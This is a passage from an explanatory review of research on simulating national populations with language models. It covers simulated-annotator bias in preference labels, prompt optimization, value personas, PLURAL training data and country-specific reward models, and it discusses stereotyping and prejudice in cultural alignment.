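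The simulated users chose the religious reply three times as often as the untrained model would have written it, yet training on their choices made it rarer. This happens because training increases the probability of whichever reply is chosen more often, and the users still chose the secular one more often. With *β* at 10, a 20-point error in the labels becomes a 97-point difference between the two trained models. If each training prompt named the country, the model would learn to give the secular reply specifically to Jordanians.

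All of this assumes that annotators always see a religious reply. If one appeared in only 15% of the sets, like the traditional replies in Zhang and colleagues' test, real people with the same tastes would choose it on about 10% of prompts (0.65 × 0.15), and simulated users on about 7%. If one appeared in 60% of the sets, the figures would be 39% and 27%. Including religious replies more often would help a lot even with biased judges, but the judges would still favor the secular reply when they saw both.

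### Why more simulated people don't help

A larger sample reduces random error, but not an error that every simulated user shares. Increasing the number of simulated users from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the 45% figure from about five points to half a point, but doesn't bring the figure any closer to 65%.

A larger panel is in fact more likely to produce the wrong label. A small panel sometimes gets the right majority by luck, and that luck runs out as the panel grows:

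| Who chooses | Chance that the majority prefers the religious reply |
|---|---|
| 11 simulated users | 37% |
| 101 simulated users | 16% |
| 1,001 simulated users | Less than 0.1% |
| 11 real people | 85% |

Repeated votes by one judge have the same limitation. They give a good estimate of what that judge prefers, but no information about anyone else's preferences. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of how to spend a fixed budget on training data, had a model vote 32 times on each pair of replies and measured how often the votes agreed. It cautions that a highly consistent judge may not reflect human preferences. The researchers also labelled some comparisons themselves to check a second model that they used for evaluation.

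More varied personas could help if they changed the simulator's choices in the right direction. Adding a thousand Jordanian personas with new names, jobs and hobbies won't do that if the simulator follows the model's default on the religious question each time.

In this example, eleven real people are a better guide than a thousand simulated ones, but only if they are drawn at random from the population. The nine Indian-born participants in PRISM were not a random sample because they all lived abroad.

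## Methods for correcting the drift

Correcting the drift requires changing the prompt, the information in it or the model itself, because simulating more people won't remove an error they all share. Researchers have tried rewording the country persona, building personas from real survey answers, and training models on data derived from those answers. Each method takes more resources and more human data than the one before it.

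### Searching for better wording

Researchers usually write a country persona by hand. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, instead used the software DSPy to search for the wording. One model proposes instructions, another answers the survey questions under each, and the software keeps the instruction that brings the answers closest to each country's real position on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

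They tuned the instruction on 80% of the countries, tested it on the other 20%, and rotated the groups so that every country served as a test. The hand-written alternative was "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name. These are the average distances for five open models, with the strongest version of the search in the last column:

| Model | No country named | Hand-written persona | Optimized prompt |
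|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The search improved on the hand-written sentence for four of the five models but made results worse for Llama 3.3. It needed a capable model to propose the instructions. When a model with 1 billion parameters proposed them, the results for Gemma and the smaller GPT-OSS were worse than with the hand-written sentence.

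These gains are large, but they were measured on the same ten questions that the software used to tune the prompts. The results show that a good wording carries over to new countries, but it was not tested on new questions. Most countries lie closer to survival values than the models' defaults do, so an instruction that pushes answers in that direction will help with many countries at once, whatever the model has learned about each. Distance on the map also does not measure variety within a country.

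### Personas made from people's own answers

Abels and colleagues build personas from people's values, whereas a typical detailed persona gives someone's age, job and religion and leaves the model to infer the person's views. They had a model turn each possible answer to the ten map questions into a sentence beginning with "You". The ten sentences that match one World Values Survey respondent's answers form a value persona. The model doing the simulation then answers a new question under many such personas, and the average of its probabilities is the prediction for the country.

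The sentences need careful wording because a model that reads only that someone disapproves of homosexuality may portray that person as conservative about everything. Abels and colleagues asked for sentences that discourage such inferences. A statement that someone voted, for example, shouldn't imply a strong interest in politics. Sentences without these hedges produced significantly larger errors. This suggests that part of the stereotyping seen in overshoot comes from what a model adds to a description, and that wording can reduce it.

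The test used 35 other survey questions, twelve models (including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3) and ten countries and territories. Nine of the places lie at the outer edge of the map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan. The tenth was the United Kingdom, as a typical WEIRD country. Places at the edge make the test hard because a model can't match them all with moderate answers.

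For most model-country pairs, value personas had a smaller average error than a "typical human" prompt, a country persona or a demographic persona. The other prompts already did fairly well for the United Kingdom. The largest improvements came in places such as Ghana, so the gap between well-represented and poorly represented countries narrowed considerably.

Abels and colleagues also found that giving the model a respondent's raw answers as examples worked less well than giving it the sentences. Adding the person's nationality made a large difference to demographic personas but only a modest one to value personas. A model that already has a description of a Ghanaian's values therefore gains little from the word "Ghana", which is also the word most likely to bring in clichés about the country. The error fell quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off, so a small sample of respondents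 could provide much of the benefit.

Some of the test questions closely resemble statements in the persona. A persona that includes the importance of God makes it easy to predict the importance of religion, and one that includes signing petitions helps predict attending demonstrations. But value personas outperformed country personas on most of the questions, including ones about confidence in the courts and cheating on taxes, so this overlap can't explain the whole advantage. Adding whether a person puts material security first improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

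### Widening the spread while keeping the average

Value personas produced more varied answers than country personas, though still much less varied than people's. The obvious fix is to raise the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities. On an ordered scale, however, this usually drags the average toward the middle. Abels and colleagues add a second adjustment that puts the average back:

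$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\,b\,r_k},\qquad\text{with } b \text{ chosen so that}\quad \sum_k r_k\,q_k=\sum_k r_k\,p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's original probability for option *k*, *r<sub>k</sub>* is that option's number on the scale, and *q<sub>k</sub>* is the new probability. A temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution. The value *b* then tilts it toward higher or lower numbers to restore the original average.

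In the invented question about consulting parents before changing jobs, "never" scores 1, "sometimes" 2 and "always" 3. Suppose a model has the right average score but gives "never" a probability of only 1%. Setting *T* to 4 changes the probabilities 0.01, 0.68 and 0.31 to 0.316, 0.908 and 0.746, and dividing these by their total gives the third row of this table. Setting *b* to 0.17 then multiplies the three values by about 1.19, 1.41 and 1.67, and dividing by the new total gives the last row.

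| | Never | Sometimes | Always | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the target country | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2.30 | 0.61 |
| Model's original answers | 1% | 68% | 31% | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Temperature of 4 alone | 16% | 46% | 38% | 2.22 | 0.49 |
| Temperature of 4 with the tilt | 13% | 44% | 43% | 2.30 | 0.47 |

The adjustment recovers most of the people who never consult their parents, but it doesn't change the average, so it can't correct an average that has drifted. It also can't produce a polarized population by itself. If a model's answers cluster in the middle, even a very large *T* only spreads them evenly over the options, so simulating a country split between two extremes still requires personas that disagree with each other.

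Abels and colleagues used human data to determine how much flattening to apply. For each question, they fitted the temperature on all the other questions, then applied it to that one. The adjusted answers matched the spread of human answers much more closely. Someone simulating a country with no survey data would have to use a temperature fitted on other data, which the study didn't test.

### A panel of four

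*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used only four personas per country: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and a national average. The persona descriptions came from World Values Survey averages. The model had to decide whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. For each of 20 countries, the researchers compared its decisions with those people made in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million such decisions. The comparison covered six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or more people over fewer.

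Their idea is that a model should move less when the personas disagree. Suppose that matching a country requires a shift of size Δ, and that *N* personas each give an estimate of the right answer with random error of variance τ². The best fraction of the panel's average shift to apply is then:

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\tau^2/N}$$

With four personas and a needed shift of 1, the fraction is 80% if the variance is 1 and 50% if it is 4. Nobody knows the needed shift in advance, so the method approximates this rule. It starts near the panel's average, searches for a small refinement that no persona strongly opposes, and keeps less of the refinement when two separate searches give different results. It also pulls each answer toward a running average of earlier answers for the same country.

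The full method reduced the distance from people's preferences by 10–24% on six of seven open models and by 3% on the smallest. But the researchers' own breakdown shows that the disagreement step had little to do with it. For Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, the results were:

| Version | Distance from people's preferences |
|---|---|
| No country named | 0.454 |
| Average of the four personas | 0.378 |
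| The same, with the running average | 0.344 |
| Full method, including disagreement | 0.346 |

Removing the refinement slightly improved the results on all seven models. The personas and the running average did most of the work.

It is less clear that the personas contributed knowledge of the country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the profile of a random country, or of the one most unlike the target, its distance from the human answers rose by at most 0.003, compared with the full method's improvement of 0.07 to 0.09, depending on the baseline. For a 14-billion-parameter version, the distance rose by about 0.02. Just making the default answers less extreme also beat the full method on four of the seven models, though the researchers used the human answers to choose how much to moderate them. Much of the gain on this test therefore seems to come from models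 becoming less certain, just as the coin toss came closer to three populations' answers than a confident model did.

### Turning survey answers into training data

The remedies above leave the model unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL to train models toward a country's values with preference data that doesn't depend on a simulated judge. They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the joint WVS and EVS file, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. They excluded questions such as whether elections are fair, because the answers don't show what advice an assistant should give.

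For each respondent and group of questions, a model received the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers. It then wrote five triplets, each containing a request for advice, a reply the person would prefer and a reply they would reject. A second prompt expanded the replies to the usual length of a chatbot's answer. According to the paper, the dataset contains about 500,000 triplets, although 2,000 people with 41 question groups each and five triplets per group would give 410,000.

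One triplet is based on the survey answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In it, her co-workers are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents at their factory, and she asks what to do. The preferred reply is to stay out of it and report the danger through official channels, while the rejected reply is an argument for joining. The two replies reflect different values, which is what Zhang and colleagues wanted from diverse candidates. The woman's survey answers determined which reply was preferred, but a model invented the factory, the strike and both arguments.

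Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and found 98% faithful to the survey answers. Occasional errors included a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. This check can't show whether the Brazilian woman would have chosen the reply the dataset attributes to her. Someone who says in a survey that they disapprove of unofficial strikes may feel differently about one after two accidents.

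To see whether models could learn from the data, the researchers used DPO to train separate copies of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested these copies against GLOBE, a study of nine cultural dimensions based on about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Each copy gave advice on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses equally or by merit, and GPT-5 Mini scored the advice from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The error is the average gap between the model's scores and the country's GLOBE scores. Testing on a different survey from the one used in training is a strength of the design.

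Training reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India) across the five countries. Telling the untrained model that the user came from the country reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. This is a weak baseline, since Wedgwood and colleagues found that mentioning a user's country usually has less effect than a country persona. Training also produced smaller gains on other models, with two Qwen models trained for Brazil improving by 6.7% and 6.0%.

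A matched test on India shows how much the survey answers contributed. Agarwal and colleagues made a second dataset with the same procedure, but started from invented personas that mentioned India in a public collection called PersonaHub. They then trained on about 5,000 triplets of each kind:

| Training data for India | Error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| Invented personas, about 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | 7.0% |
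| Survey answers, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| Survey answers, all Indian triplets | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With the same amount of data, real survey answers produced more than twice the improvement that invented personas did. Part of the advantage may come from the choice of people, since the survey respondents, unlike the invented personas, were a representative sample. The test covers only one country.

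### What local evaluators thought

In the human evaluation, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote them, and chose the one more typical of values commonly held in their country. The estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL model's reply over the untrained model's was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the Brazilian result wasn't significant. Against a model trained on the Community Alignment dataset, whose labels come from real annotators, the probability was 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, where people showed almost no preference.

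The researchers picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so these figures probably overstate the difference a user would notice in ordinary conversation. The evaluators weren't typical of their countries. Of the 68 Indians, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Asking what is typical reduces the effect of the evaluators' own tastes, but it may reward clichés. One evaluator called a suggestion to start a family WhatsApp group "quintessentially Indian", which could be praise for accuracy or for a familiar image.

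### Five models that ended up alike

The trained models differed from each other much less than the countries do. Across the nine GLOBE dimensions, the average distance was 0.494 between two of the five countries and 0.089 between two of the trained models. The models therefore kept about 18% of the variation between countries.

The training method caused some of this loss. When the researchers trained the models to imitate the preferred replies (supervised fine-tuning) instead of using DPO, the models kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The data contained much more of the variation than that. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the differences between preferred and rejected replies 78% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

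Training reduced the error, but the Indian model was still 0.943 away from India, nearly twice the average distance between two countries. Some of that gap may exist because managers filled in a questionnaire while a model scored the advice, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly on the same scale. But with a gap this large, it is unclear how much of the improvement was specific to India. If all five models mostly moved in the same direction, a model trained for Malaysia might match India almost as well as the Indian model does. Testing each model against the other four countries would settle this.

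Ziaei's experiment with survey answers made simulated people within a country too alike, and DPO on PLURAL made the simulated countries too alike, even though the average error fell in both cases.

### Reward models for particular countries

Oh and colleagues worked on the reward model instead. Their starting point was a general reward model and the choices that PRISM's participants made in seven countries. Many of those choices are ones that almost anybody would make, and others are probably mistakes. The method drops most pairs on which the general model already agrees with the local person. When it disagrees, the pair receives a weight:

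$$W=\min\left(e^{(r_+-r_-)/s},\,1\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>+</sub> is the general model's score for the reply the person preferred, *r*<sub>−</sub> is its score for the rejected reply, and *s* controls how quickly the weight falls. With *s* at 1, a pair counts for 37% if the general model scores the rejected reply one point higher than the preferred one, and for 5% if the gap is three points. The country's reward model therefore learns mainly from mild disagreements.

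Across the seven countries, the general model correctly predicted people's choices 58.6% of the time on average. Ordinary training on each country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the new method, with tuned settings, reached 63.4%. With a larger and newer reward model, the new method's best version scored 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. Most of the benefit therefore came from using local data, not from the new method.

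The method did better on GlobalOpinionQA, where average similarity to public opinion in Chile, Mexico, Canada and Australia rose from 82.99 to 89.68 out of 100, although similarity for Australia fell slightly. The average excludes New Zealand and Israel because Oh and colleagues tested only countries where their method had beaten ordinary training on PRISM.

The weighting creates a problem for correcting drift. If the general reward model has a Western default, its preferences will differ most from local people's where the cultural differences are strongest, and the formula gives those pairs the least weight. A Jordanian's choice of the religious condolence message would count for little if the general model strongly preferred the secular one. On pairs where the general model's preference had differed from local people's, the new models matched the local choice only 28.7% of the time, compared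 with 27.4% after ordinary training.

Oh and colleagues don't regard a low figure here as a failure, because a model that follows every unusual preference may be learning errors or extreme views. Their examples of heavily discounted replies partly support this view. One is a rambling story in coarse language, and another ends in stray computer code. But a third describes a New Zealand political party as being for middle-aged white people. A participant may have liked that blunt opinion, and the formula can't distinguish it from the stray code.

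### Whether the remedies defeat the purpose

Developers simulate people to avoid collecting human data, and every one of these remedies needs some:

| Remedy | Human data it uses |
|---|---|
| Optimized prompts | Map positions of a set of countries, which need not include the target |
| Value personas | Ten answers from each person in a sample from the target country |
| Four-persona panel | Average survey answers in the target country, by age group |
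| PLURAL | Survey answers from 100 people in the target country |
| Country-steered reward models | Choices between chatbot replies by people in the target country |

Abels and colleagues reply that they don't aim to replace participants where researchers can reach them or have an ethical duty to ask them. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the surveys already exist and are larger and more rigorous than any feasible annotation effort. These replies are good but limited. A national survey happens once, and a developer may want answers to hundreds of questions that it didn't include. The survey becomes more useful if ten existing answers help predict a new one.

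Survey replies can't correct the drift for countries that have no survey. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that the latest World Values Survey covers about 66 countries and territories, and that their fallback for the rest, hand-written personas, remains untested. On a benchmark for the Middle East and North Africa, where half the countries had no survey data of their own, simpler prompting did better than their method.

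Existing surveys also don't cover choices between chatbot replies. PLURAL's survey answers may show that a woman values religion, but a model still has to infer what that implies for a condolence message, and only people in the country can check that inference. The 176 evaluators show how modest this check can be, but there were none in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so the inferences for those countries went unchecked.

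### Representation and prejudice

A remedy that works will also reproduce views that a developer may not want. Some survey respondents say that men should have more right to a job than women, or that taking bribes can be justified. PLURAL includes replies that argue for those positions and marks those replies as preferred. Agarwal and colleagues say they chose not to impose their own values on the data, and leave others to decide how to handle the conflict.

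Averaged over the five countries, training improved the models' match on most GLOBE dimensions, but hardly changed it on gender egalitarianism and worsened it on humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models' existing safety training limited the change on gender, since matching some countries would require less egalitarian advice. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and safety training wouldn't obviously explain the worse match on humane orientation.

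Dao-Sy and colleagues answer the objection differently. They argue that a close match shows only that a model reports a population's preferences well, not that the majority view should govern a decision. They want ethical review and the people affected to settle that question.

As with the Tajik answers on wife-beating, a simulated survey should reproduce prejudices that people really hold, but using them as training labels is dangerous. A developer could leave PLURAL's questions on gender and jobs out of training and say so publicly. That seems better than the weighting used by Oh and colleagues, which can discount a prejudice and a harmless religious preference for the same reason, without anyone deciding to exclude either.

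Matching a model to a population's values can also misrepresent an individual user. One Japanese evaluator described a national emphasis on harmony, then added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity." A model trained to give typical Japanese advice would serve that person badly. Agarwal and colleagues accept that defaulting to a country's average risks stereotyping users, but warn that ignoring national tendencies can erase real differences. They offer PLURAL as a way to study the problem and don't recommend a default.

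Dao-Sy and colleagues say more firmly that a system must never infer someone's values from their nationality, and should use the person's own stated preferences when it has them. Abels and colleagues also warn that better predictions for a population don't imply accurate predictions for individuals. They start each persona from a different respondent's answers, which at least keeps the dissenters in a simulated panel. An assistant talking to a real customer in Accra has no such answers, but it can ask her what she wants.
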